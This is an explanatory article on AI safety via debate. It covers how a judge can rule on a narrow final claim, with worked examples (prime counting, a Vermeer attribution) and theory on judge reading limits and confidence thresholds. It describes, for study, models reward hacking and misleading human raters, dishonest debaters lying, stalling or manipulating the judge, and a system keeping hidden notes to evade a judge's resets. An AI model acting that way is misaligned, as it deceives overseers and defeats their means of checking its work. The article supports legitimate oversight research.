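# Can a judge decide an AI debate from its final statement?

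## What does the judge do in a debate between AI systems?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot answer or check without help. Two AI systems argue about a question before a judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI model. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that two capable systems would narrow a large dispute, statement by statement, until it depended on a claim small enough for the judge to check. The method works only if the verdict on that claim also holds for the original question.

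### Why some work is hard to supervise

Developers train AI models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or compare a model's outputs and training makes the model produce highly rated kinds of output more often. A second AI model can supply the ratings instead. Either way, the model being trained gets better at earning high ratings, which is the same as doing the task well only as long as the rater can tell good work from bad.

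Training can amplify a rater's systematic errors, a problem usually called reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, note that it gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it rates. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gives evidence that it also happens with human raters. Its experiments compared training on an imperfect reward with training on correctness, where a program, for example, earned a reward only if it passed every test. The imperfect reward led models to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. Training on correctness had much less of this effect, but it requires an answer key, which nobody has for the hardest questions.

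*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with no answer key, in which an AI agent carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many small decisions, each with several defensible options, and must follow unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing only the most surprising one. Even an expert would find it very difficult to judge the full output directly. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. In the conference talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) explains it as the problem of giving useful feedback on work that the supervisor can neither do nor check.

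### Three levels of supervision

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by what a human supervisor can contribute. At the easiest level, a person can demonstrate the task, for instance by labelling an image or steering a robotic gripper to pick up a block, and the system learns by imitation.

At the next level, nobody can demonstrate the task, but people can still recognise success. One example is a simulated robot that has to do a backflip. No human could control its joints by hand, but anyone can watch two attempts and say which looks more like a backflip.

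At the hardest level, a person cannot judge the result even with an explanation, because the behaviour is too complicated or the flaw in the answer too subtle. Developers could train a system to point out flaws as well as give answers. But the person may be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real, so the criticism must itself be criticised, and that second criticism may also be flawed. Irving and colleagues see debate as the natural limit of this series, in which the two sides keep answering each other until the judge has enough information to decide.

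The levels are based on the distinction between generation, which is producing an answer, proof or argument, and verification, which is checking one that somebody else produced. Verification is often far easier. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) uses a standard example from computer science, a logical formula with many variables that can each be true or false. Finding values that make the whole formula true may take an enormous search. But an AI system can convince a person that such values exist just by providing them, because the person can put them into the formula and check that it is true.

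The program AlphaZero plays the board game Go far above human level, so no human player can tell it which move to make next. But it is easy to see who has won a finished game, and according to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, this made it possible to train the program by having it play against itself. Irving and colleagues treat a game of Go as a kind of debate about the opening move. One copy of the program proposes a move, another copy answers it, and they continue until the game ends and a novice can count the score.

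### The rules of the game

The 2018 version of the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), so each tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

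The judge follows instructions in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues suggest this one: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the judge only has to decide between competing solutions, rather than work out the answer.

The verdict then becomes a training signal. In Kenton and colleagues' version, one debater solves a mathematics problem, the other criticises the solution, and a judge model votes eight times on the exchange. If six votes favour the solution, its author receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. No debate is needed after training, since the trained system can state its answer at step 2 and stop. Judging every debate during training would still take people a lot of time, so Irving and colleagues propose training another model to predict human verdicts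 and judge most of the debates. They assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

Both debaters can be copies of the same model, which keeps them about equal in strength. A much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. The original 2018 rules don't require either debater to lie, and both may defend the same answer. Researchers testing the method often assign the sides instead. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave one debater a true statement about a scientific or technological development and the other a false one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, stayed closer to the original rules and let the second debater agree with the first. Below, "the honest debater" means the one who defends the true answer with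 true statements, and "the opponent" means the dishonest debater.

The debaters compete for a zero-sum reward, so each gains by exposing the other's lies. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty instead, but noted that the designers have no independent test of honesty, so the two systems could agree on lies that sound consistent.

Whether debate leads the judge to the right answer then depends on what the paper calls its central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper presents this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. People at OpenAI played an informal game that illustrates it. Two human debaters see a photograph that the judge cannot see. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says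 the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that fits both his first one and the rest of the picture, while Alice can describe what is there. The disagreement eventually narrows to the colour of a single pixel, which the rules allow Alice to reveal to the judge.

The honest side gains a further advantage from the judging rule that a debater needs to show a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent has made. In competitive human debating, by contrast, a team loses credit for every argument it leaves unanswered. Irving and colleagues concede that human judges may find the rule unintuitive and keep believing an emotionally convincing argument after another argument from the same debater has been shown to be flawed.

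The authors hope that, if the central claim holds, two well-trained debaters will both settle on telling the truth as convincingly as they can, because neither could do better by switching to lies. If the claim fails, the same training produces skilled liars. They acknowledge that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds dangerous. Their experimental evidence was limited to a single test on images of handwritten digits, with a machine as the judge.

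### The vacation example

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. A judge who hears only this cannot tell whether a better destination exists. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. If the judge could reliably rank any two destinations, the debate could end here. It would even find the best destination in the world, because whenever Alice named anything less than the best, Bob would name something better and win.

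But Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for a trip to Bali, which the judge had overlooked. Alaska again looks like the better choice. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, so Bali now looks better unless Alice has an answer.

The debate ends when a debater resigns because it no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels sure. The judge may have felt quite sure of Bali after the opening answers, having forgotten about the passport, and just as sure of Alaska one statement later, never having heard of expedited service. Both times the judge was missing a relevant fact and had no way of noticing. The stopping rule relies on the debaters because they are better placed to know what remains to be said.

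Debate also relies on the debaters' willingness to stop. A debater who is losing a zero-sum game loses nothing more by continuing to talk, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) lists stalling to avoid defeat and confusing the judge among the incentives that such games create. The fixed limit on statements restricts stalling but can end a debate too early. To check whether it has, Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion at several points during the debate. The opinion should have stopped changing by the last statement. If each new statement still changes the judge's mind, the method is not working. But a steady opinion is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge's view will also stay the same when neither debater knows the fact that would overturn it.

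A debater who switches to a new answer loses. Suppose Alice proposes Alaska, Bob replies with Bali, and Alice then says that on reflection the answer is Hawaii. Bob should win at that point, even if Hawaii really is the best choice, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. The rule makes sense for fully trained debaters, who should have opened with their best answer, though it would be a strange way for friends planning a trip to treat a good idea.

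### From the whole argument to the final statement

The vacation debate leaves out nearly everything that bears on the choice. For example, it doesn't mention that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, that it is currently February, or that Hawaii is both warm and in the United States. All the claims and sub-claims that support an answer form a debate tree, with the answer at the top and the narrowest claims at the bottom. The tree is usually far too large to show to anyone. A single debate follows one path down the tree that the debaters choose. The last and narrowest claim on the path is the final statement, also called a leaf. In OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the method, *AI safety via debate*, this is where the dispute reaches a claim "simple enough for direct judging".

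In the debate that Harth (2020) describes in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, the judge rules only on the last step in dispute. One debater argues from A to B, from B to C and from C to D, and the opponent attacks a single part of the step from B to C. The debaters then set aside the rest of the argument, and the first debater defends that part by laying out the smaller steps inside it. The opponent picks one of these, and they continue until the judge can see whether the disputed step is valid. If it is invalid, the larger step that contains it fails, and so on up to the whole argument. If it is valid, the first debater wins outright, because the opponent could have attacked anywhere and the judge infers that no other place was weaker. Harth adds that this inference needs a strong opponent, since a weak one may miss the real flaw. The 2018 rules, by contrast, put the whole exchange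 before the judge.

Theorists describe a good debate game by two properties, both of which assume that each debater makes the best moves available. Completeness means that a debater who defends a true answer with true statements can always win, whatever the opponent tries. Soundness means that a debater who defends a false answer loses. In the formal version by Li and colleagues, this happens with overwhelming probability, provided that the opponent follows the prescribed strategy. A game needs both properties, because a judge who accepted every answer would make the game complete but not sound. The proofs also assume that the judge, however limited, makes no mistakes, which isn't true of human judges.

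To decide a debate from its final statement, the judge therefore needs a last claim that is easy enough to check and whose truth settles the original question. The vacation debate ends with a claim about how long expedited passport service takes, which the judge can look up in a minute. But OpenAI warned that people may judge even the simplest disputed facts badly, because they lack the ability or believe what they want to believe. The passport claim could also be true without settling the original question. Expedited service may take two weeks when the flight to Bali leaves in ten days, or Bali may have a worse drawback that Alice never found.

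## Why can checking one small claim settle a large question?

The fact that expedited passport service takes two weeks bears on the whole vacation question only because of how the debaters reached it. Each debater wanted to win and could have attacked anything the other had said, and their dispute ended up being about this fact. Without that debate, a judge who learned the fact would have learned almost nothing about vacations.

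Suppose Alice's answer rests on a hundred small claims and the judge has time to check one. If a single claim is false and the judge picks at random, the check will almost certainly miss it. If her opponent Bob picks instead and knows which claim is false, he will choose that one, because any other choice loses him the debate. So when the claim Bob picks turns out to be true, the judge can infer that the other ninety-nine would have survived a check too. Irving and colleagues describe the entire debate tree as the reason for an answer, and the single path that strong debaters choose as evidence about the whole tree. As Harth noted, the inference fails if Bob is too weak to find the false claim.

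The same reasoning applies to Go. Whether an opening move is good depends on every possible continuation, which is far too many to examine. But one game between strong players is evidence about the move, since each player looked for the replies that would hurt the other most. Irving and colleagues add that an amateur can estimate which of two professionals is better by seeing who wins a single game. The amateur learns much less about the individual moves, and may not be able to say which were mistakes even after seeing the final score.

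### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues work through a debate about how many primes there are up to some limit. A limit of 100 makes the debate small enough to follow by hand. There are 25 primes up to 100, 15 of them up to 50. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100. The judge can test whether one number is prime but does not want to test a hundred.

Alice has to split the range in two and give a count for each half. Bob says which half he disputes, Alice splits that half, and they continue until a single number remains. Alice's total is one prime too high, so her counts for the two halves can't both be right. She gives the true count for 1–50 and adds the extra prime to her count for 51–100.

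| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 | 2 in 89–91, 0 in 92–94 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 89–90, 1 in 91 | 91 |

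The final statement is "91 is prime". This is false, because 91 = 7 × 13, so Alice loses as long as the judge does not mistake 91 for a prime.

Bob could still have caught Alice if she had hidden the surplus elsewhere. Two true counts add up to the true total, so whenever her total for a range is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob can follow the false count into smaller ranges. Her best opening is therefore the true total, 25, because she can then give true counts at every step, and Bob ends up disputing a correct number.

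The method becomes more useful as the range grows, because doubling the range adds only one more split. A debate about the primes up to a million takes about 20 splits. For primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰), it takes 100 splits, and then a computer can quickly test the one number that remains. Counting those primes directly with the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a thousand trillion.

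### The checks along the way

Before testing 91, this judge has to confirm six additions down the path, starting with 15 + 11 = 26 and 6 + 5 = 11. Saying that the judge decides from the final statement alone is therefore a simplification.

If the judge didn't check that the counts for the parts add up to the total, Alice could claim 26 primes and then give the true counts for the two halves, 15 and 10. Whichever half Bob disputed, the debate would end in a true statement about some number, and Alice would win with a false total. Finding that 91 is not prime counts against the claim of 26 only because the judge has checked every step between them.

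Each of these checks is local, since it involves only one disputed count and its two parts. A judge who could keep only three statements in mind at a time could still do it. Irving and colleagues consider a debate of 100 statements, judged by a person who can understand only three consecutive ones. In theory, this limit doesn't make the judge less powerful, as long as the statements are reasonably short. An amateur can judge a game of Go this way, by checking that each move is legal and then counting the final board, because the board always shows everything the next move depends on. In an ordinary argument, however, statement 80 may depend on a qualification in statement 12, which the judge can no longer see. Irving and colleagues suspect that people who see only a few statements at a time will be weaker judges or make more mistakes.

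They also imagine a dispute over a proof that is thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they narrow the dispute to one logical inference. By naming the *first* mistake, Alice has accepted everything before it, so she can't keep raising new objections. The judge may then be able to check the inference without knowing what all its terms mean. The authors expect this to leave readers uneasy, and experiments are needed to find out whether people are good at such checks.

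### Arguments that run in sequence

A long calculation seems harder to split into parts than a count, because each step needs the result of the one before. Irving and colleagues split it by asking the debater for the state at the halfway point. If Alice claims to know the outcome of a simulation with a million steps, she states the result after 500,000 steps and after 1,000,000. Bob says which half contains an error, and Alice then gives the state at the midpoint of that half. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can work out.

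This requires every step to have exactly one correct result. If the simulation includes random noise, Alice can choose the noise that favors her. Any one coin toss may come up heads, so a judge who checks a single toss will find nothing wrong with a record of a thousand heads in a row. The 2018 paper left this problem open. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* later introduced a way around it, which *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) revisits. Alice has to state the probability of each next result instead of the result itself. Bob can stop the debate at any probability he thinks is wrong, and the judge uses repeated samples to settle the dispute.

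*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives an example closer to everyday work. One AI system, the coder, writes a large and complex change to a program, and a second, the reviewer, reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step on that input and argues that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library function, saying that the library does not behave as the coder claims. The coder points to the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version of the library than the one documented.

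A human judge can look up the version number quickly, without having read the rest of the code. As with the primes, the judge sees only one path through a very large tree, and the reviewer had a strong incentive to choose the path most damaging to the coder. But here the steps aren't connected by arithmetic. The judge has to work out whether a different version would undermine the coder's defence, and that depends on how the two versions differ.

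### From P to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues prove that a judge can decide harder classes of problems in this way as the debate gets longer. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that examines a statement and outputs true or false. The algorithm must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. The debaters have no such limit.

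| Statements in the debate | The answer is yes if … | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | the judge's own check of the question succeeds | P |
| One | Alice has a statement that passes the judge's check | NP |
| Two | Alice has a statement that passes whatever Bob replies | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number, *n* | Alice can win against every sequence of replies | ΣₙP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the length of the question | Alice can win against every sequence of replies | PSPACE |

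P contains the questions the judge can answer unaided. NP contains those for which a "yes" has a short proof the judge can check. For example, a solution to a logical formula is hard to find but easy to test. With two statements, the judge can also handle questions about the best option, such as where to go on vacation. Together, the classes with a fixed number of alternating statements make up the polynomial hierarchy.

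PSPACE contains every question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. Counting primes is in PSPACE because a computer can go through the numbers one at a time, storing only the current number and the count so far. Finding perfect play in Go is also in PSPACE if the number of turns is limited.

The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer. The proof uses the textbook result that any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a sentence of the form "there is an *x*₀ such that for every *x*₁ there is an *x*₂ …", ending in a condition that is easy to check. Alice chooses the values that follow "there is", and Bob chooses those that follow "for every". Alice always has a choice that keeps her winning if the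 sentence is true, and Bob does if it is false.

Take the sentence "There is a number *x* from 1 to 3 such that for every number *y* from 1 to 3, *x* + *y* is even." Testing it directly could mean checking up to nine pairs. In a debate, Alice, who defends the sentence, might choose 1 for *x*, and Bob, who disputes it, might choose 2 for *y*. The judge adds them, gets an odd number, and declares Bob the winner. Because the sentence is false, Bob can make the sum odd whatever Alice chooses. But if he had carelessly chosen 1, the sum would have been even and Alice would have won. A judge who sees only the two numbers and their sum cannot tell that Bob played badly.

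Debate cannot decide anything outside PSPACE, because a computer can play through every possible debate one path at a time and reuse the same memory for each. Researchers write this result and its converse together as DEBATE = PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues warn that these arguments are "analogies only", and they do not expect any trainable system to solve every problem in PSPACE. They conclude from the theorem that weak supervision need not be the limit in principle, and the limit could be how capable the models are and how well developers can train them. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which real debaters lack.

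### How little the judge has to read

The theorem lets the judge read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask how much the judge could leave unread. They define debate query complexity as the smallest total number of bits from the question and the debate that a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict.

The main tool is cross-examination. Alice writes out her entire calculation at once, Bob points to one place where it goes wrong, and the judge looks only there. Suppose the calculation is a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. If there are *s* gates, naming one takes log₂ *s* bits. The judge reads those bits, plus the gate's two inputs and the output Alice claimed for it, which makes log₂ *s*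 + 3 bits in all. For a circuit with a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

In the prime debate, Alice would write down her counts for all the ranges in advance. Bob could then point to either a sum that does not add up or a single number that she has classified wrongly, and the judge would check only that. Bob would check the six additions instead of the judge, since he will report any mistake that helps him. This brings the judge much closer to deciding from one claim alone, but Alice has to write out the whole tree of counts.

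Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this to every problem in PSPACE by applying cross-examination to the judge's own work. After an ordinary debate, Alice also writes out each step the judge would take to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a false step. The number of bits the judge must read then grows only with the logarithm of *n*, the length of the input. Conversely, any problem that debate can decide with this little reading is in PSPACE/poly, a wider class that allows the computer a limited amount of fixed advice for each input length.

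No protocol can do much better. Each bit's value determines which of two places the judge looks next, so a judge who reads *k* bits can reach at most 2ᵏ places. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge must be able to reach every one of them, so *k* must be at least log₂ *n*. Letting the judge make random choices and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

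For an input of a million bits, the judge needs at least roughly 20 queries on any question that depends on the whole input, because the logarithm of a million is about 20. The authors conclude that around 20 queries are enough however complex the problem, which is too generous because the upper limit also contains a constant that varies with the problem. If the judge's original check needed a circuit of *n*³ gates, the formula would give about 63 bits, which is still a tiny part of the debate.

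Counting bits also leaves out how hard each one is to assess, so other theorists count the questions a person has to answer. They model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question put to it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes the aim of debate theory as solving broad classes of problems with few queries to this oracle. *Doubly-Efficient Debate* had already shown in 2023 that a constant number of queries can be enough for any polynomial-time computation, under suitable assumptions and with debaters who also run in polynomial time. Its example is a long legal contract drafted by a language model, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. The person rating the contract would see a small number of sentences, and that number would not grow with the contract's length. However, the debaters must be able to write out reasoning so complete that a person with enough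 time could check all of it.

All these results assume that one of the debaters argues for the right answer. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) call this a strong assumption and explain why it helps. A judge who can question only one AI system can't efficiently check every kind of computation that consults an oracle. A debate avoids this limit because one of the experts is honest.

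In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) remove the honest debater and restrict the problems instead. Their method covers robust computations, whose results stay the same even if a certain fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. A single AI system states the result and commits to a complete record of the calculation, including every answer it says the oracle gave. If the result is false, more than that fraction of the recorded answers must be false too, so the judge can expect to catch one by sampling a few at random. To stop the system from adapting its account to the questions, the judge saves a copy of its state and restores it before each question. The system then cannot know what else the judge has asked, unless it has kept notes somewhere that the judge did not reset.

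Guan and colleagues tested this with a weak image classifier as the oracle. The computation showed the classifier many random six-pixel views of a handwritten digit and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a particular digit. As the number of views grew from 256 to about 67 million, the median number of oracle queries the judge needed stayed between 74 and 80. They acknowledge that the task was easy. They selected images with clear majorities, and the judge could have settled a simple vote by sampling about as many views without any AI system. At the largest sizes, the system being checked also needed about 60 times as much computing time as the vote.

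The prime count shows what an honest debater adds. A wrong answer about a single number changes the total, so the count isn't robust. A judge who tested ten of the hundred numbers at random would miss 91 nine times out of ten, while Bob reaches it in six moves.

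## What must be true for the final statement to be enough?

In the prime count, addition connected each claim to the ones below it, and every branch ended in a number the judge could test. Most arguments have neither feature, so Harth worked out what they would need instead, using a simplified game he calls Ideal Debate. Its debaters are as capable as possible, and its judge is an ordinary human who does nothing until the end.

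### The rules of Ideal Debate

Alice answers the question and gives an explanation, which is a list of claims that together imply her answer. Bob picks one claim from the list. Alice then either explains that claim with a new list, from which Bob again picks one, or ends the debate. She must end it after a finite number of steps. The judge then tries to verify the last claim Bob picked. Alice wins if the judge succeeds, and Bob wins otherwise.

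Suppose the question is whether Vermeer painted a certain picture, and Alice answers that he did not. Her explanation has four claims:

1. The original paint layer contains titanium white.
2. Nobody made titanium white paint before the twentieth century.
3. Vermeer died in 1675.
4. Claims 1 to 3 imply that Vermeer did not paint the picture.

Alice has to include claim 4 because a list of true facts can fail to support an answer. If claim 1 referred only to "the picture" and not its original layer, the pigment could have come from a modern restorer. All three facts might then be true of a genuine Vermeer, and Bob could attack only the inference in claim 4. Without that claim, he would have nothing false to point to, and Alice would win with a bad argument.

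Harth considered giving Bob a special move for denying that an explanation supports its conclusion, but decided against it because he sees no sharp line between inferences and other claims. His example is the proof that there are infinitely many primes. The result follows from the axioms of set theory, so a debate about it is, strictly speaking, only about inferences, even though most of the claims sound like plain facts. An inference can also be hard to verify, and Alice may have to break it into smaller ones.

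Bob isn't allowed to respond with a rival argument. In the comments below his essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski gives an example of what could happen if Bob did. One debater says 2 + 2 = 4 and derives this from 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. The other says 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 3 is one more than 2. He admits he can't say which of the first debater's claims is wrong, but insists his own argument proves one of them must be. If the debate moves to his argument, he can defend 2 + 3 = 6 in the same way and continue forever without reaching a claim anyone can check. In Ideal Debate, he would have to dispute one of the first debater's claims, and he would lose.

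### How difficult a claim is

Harth gives each claim a difficulty, a number for how hard it is for a particular judge to verify that the claim is true. Understanding a claim may be much easier than verifying it. Most people can follow the statement that, for any finite set of primes, one can construct a prime outside it, but few could confirm this unaided. The scale is arbitrary, so Harth sets the hardest claim the judge can still verify at 1. In the debate about the painting, the numbers would differ for a chemist and an art historian, and some people could not judge the debate at all.

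A short claim can be hard to judge, because the judge must also understand everything it refers to. Nobody can judge "*y* is prime" without knowing what *y* is. Claims late in a debate tend to be harder because they rely on more terms from earlier steps. But Alice can leave out the details of anything Bob doesn't challenge. In a mathematical proof, she might say that a function with two useful properties exists. If Bob accepts that, she never has to construct the function, which could have taken pages.

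Here are some invented difficulties for the judge of the painting:

| Claim | Difficulty | Alice's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Vermeer did not paint the picture | 8 | Claims 1–4 |
| 1. The original paint layer contains titanium white | 3 | Claims 1a–1c |
| 1a. A laboratory found titanium white in sample 7 | 0.3 | None |
| 1b. Sample 7 came from the original paint layer | 0.8 | None |
| 1c. Claims 1a and 1b imply claim 1 | 0.9 | None |
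| 2. Nobody made titanium white paint before the twentieth century | 0.6 | None |
| 3. Vermeer died in 1675 | 0.1 | None |
| 4. Claims 1–3 imply the answer | 0.4 | None |

The judge rules only on the final statement, so Harth defines a path's difficulty as the difficulty of that statement. The judge could not verify the answer or claim 1 directly, but Alice can explain both. Bob wants the judge to fail, so he chooses the path with the hardest final statement, which runs through claim 1 to claim 1c. Claim 1c has a difficulty of 0.9, which the judge can still verify, so Alice wins.

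Alice could have argued from the brushwork instead. Suppose the hardest final statement in that tree has a difficulty of 1.7. Bob would lead the debate there, and Alice would lose with a true answer. She therefore chooses the tree whose hardest path is easiest. Harth's condition for a true answer to win is:

min over trees *T* (max over paths *p* in *T* of *d*(*p*)) ≤ 1

Here *T* is any debate tree Alice could use to support the answer, and *d*(*p*) is the difficulty of the final statement on path *p*. If the pigment and the brushwork are her only options, the left side is the smaller of 0.9 and 1.7, which is 0.9.

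### The theorem

The condition describes the choices of two perfect debaters, but Harth proves that it is equivalent to one that doesn't involve debaters. An honest Alice can win exactly when explanations lead, step by step, from her answer to claims the judge can verify. These explanations only have to exist, because Alice is capable enough to find them, whereas in a related method called iterated amplification a human has to find them.

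The proof builds a set of claims, starting with every claim the judge can verify directly. In the example, these are 1a, 1b, 1c, 2, 3 and 4. Each round then adds every claim that has an explanation made up entirely of claims already in the set. Claim 1 has a difficulty of 3, but it enters in the first round because 1a, 1b and 1c are in the set. The answer enters in the second round.

Harth shows by induction that a claim is in the set after *k* rounds exactly when Alice has a winning tree for it with at most *k* levels of explanation. For *k* = 0, she gives no explanation and the judge verifies the claim directly. Suppose this holds for some *k*, and a new claim enters in the next round. The claim has an explanation whose parts are already in the set, so Alice has a winning tree for each part. She joins these trees under the new claim, which may add a level of explanation. Every path still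 ends where it did in one of the smaller trees, so the judge can verify every ending.

For the other direction, removing the top claim from a winning tree with *k* + 1 levels leaves a winning tree with at most *k* levels for each claim in the top explanation. All of those claims are in the set after *k* rounds, so the next round adds the claim they explain.

The number of rounds is also the number of explanations Alice may need to give. If the rules allowed her only one explanation, the painting debate could end at claim 1, with a difficulty of 3, and she would lose. In the comments on Demski's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives a similar argument that an honest first debater always wins a debate of unlimited length. For the argument to hold with a fixed limit, every question would need a tree that fits within that limit, which Shah presumes is false.

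Some true answers can't be justified to a judge, however long the debate. Demski imagines that Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, and that no argument can now establish this. "Fish" is then the right answer to what Plato ate, but no explanation connects it to anything a judge could verify. Shah replied that the honest answer would be to say that the question can't be answered from the available information, or to guess based on what people in ancient Greece usually ate.

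### How sure the judge must be

The theorem depends on what it means to verify a claim. Harth objected when a summary of his work described the judge as deciding whether the final statement was true or not, because this made the decision sound symmetrical. The judge has to choose between "very confident that it's true" and anything else, so a judge who is 80% confident must rule for Bob. The standard has to be this strict because Alice decides when to stop. If a claim only had to seem more likely true than false, she could stop at something complicated and plausible that the judge couldn't check.

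We therefore learn less from a verdict for Bob than from a verdict for Alice. The final statement may have been false, or the judge may have been unsure. If Alice fails to establish that Vermeer did not paint the picture, it doesn't follow that he did. Someone would have to defend the claim that he did in a separate debate, and the judge might reject it too. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this gap by requiring, as part of their definition, that the debater with the true answer can always win.

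Kenton and colleagues used a strict rule of this kind in one version of their judge's instructions. Alice may rely on facts from a typical undergraduate mathematics degree, but if she cites an advanced theorem or a research paper without a complete proof, the judge must mark her solution incorrect. They warn the judge that Alice might cite results that do not exist. The rule prevents her from winning with invented results, but it also requires the judge to reject a correct solution that cites a real advanced theorem without proving it.

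With a stricter threshold, a single unclear claim can make a true answer lose. Suppose the judge of the painting is 92% confident in claim 1c and at least 96% confident in every other claim where the debate could end. Alice wins if the threshold is 90%, but if it is 95%, Bob leads the debate to claim 1c and she loses.

The risk grows with the size of the tree. Suppose 2% of true final statements fall short of the threshold at random, and Alice can't predict which ones. A tree with six endings then has an 11% chance of containing at least one such statement, and a tree with a hundred endings has an 87% chance. If a stricter threshold raises the 2% to 5%, these chances rise to 26% and more than 99%. The verdict is also the training signal, so rejecting one of these statements penalizes Alice for a true answer and rewards Bob for finding something unclear in a sound argument.

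In return, a strict threshold should let fewer false answers through, but only if judges' confidence reflects how often they are right. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges gave probabilities throughout debates about a story, from which the debaters revealed only a few per cent of the text. In every setting, judges were overconfident when they gave 90% or more, the range that a strict threshold accepts. Below 90%, judges of debates between humans tended to be underconfident, so a strict threshold would also reject answers that were right more often than the judges thought.

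The confidence threshold does worse in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). Of 297 judges in debates that the experimenters had manipulated, 86 rated their confidence 6 or 7, the two highest levels. These judges were right less than half the time, and overall accuracy did not differ meaningfully with confidence. Accepting only their judgements would have discarded 71% of the total without making the rest reliable. Judges in both experiments assessed a whole debate rather than one final statement, so the figures are only indirect evidence about Ideal Debate.

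### When Alice defends a false answer

Harth's theorem establishes completeness, since it says when an honest Alice can win. It doesn't establish soundness, because a dishonest Alice might win too.

A false answer leads to a false final statement if Bob plays well. If every claim in an explanation were true, including the claim that the others imply the answer, the answer would be true. Any explanation of a false answer therefore contains at least one false claim, and Bob points to it. If Alice explains that claim, her new explanation must also contain a false claim, and Bob points to that one, so whenever she stops, the claim left for the judge is false.

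Suppose Vermeer did paint the picture, but sample 7 came from a patch that a restorer repainted in 1950. Claims 2, 3 and 4 are still true, so Bob points to claim 1. Claim 1a is true because the laboratory did find titanium white in the sample, and the inference in 1c is valid, so Bob points to 1b, and Alice stops. The judge now has to decide whether sample 7 came from the original paint layer. If the sample is wrongly labelled as original paint and the judge trusts the label, Alice wins with a false answer, even though Bob made no mistake.

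The difficulty numbers can't rule this out, because they measure how hard it is to verify a true claim, not how easily a judge might accept a false one. Alice can also choose among explanations, so she will look for one whose false claim the judge is likely to believe. Harth has conflicting intuitions about her chances. She needs a final statement that looks simple and obviously true but is false, which sounds to him extremely hard to find. But she may be far more intelligent than the judge and able to manipulate them while appearing to follow the rules.

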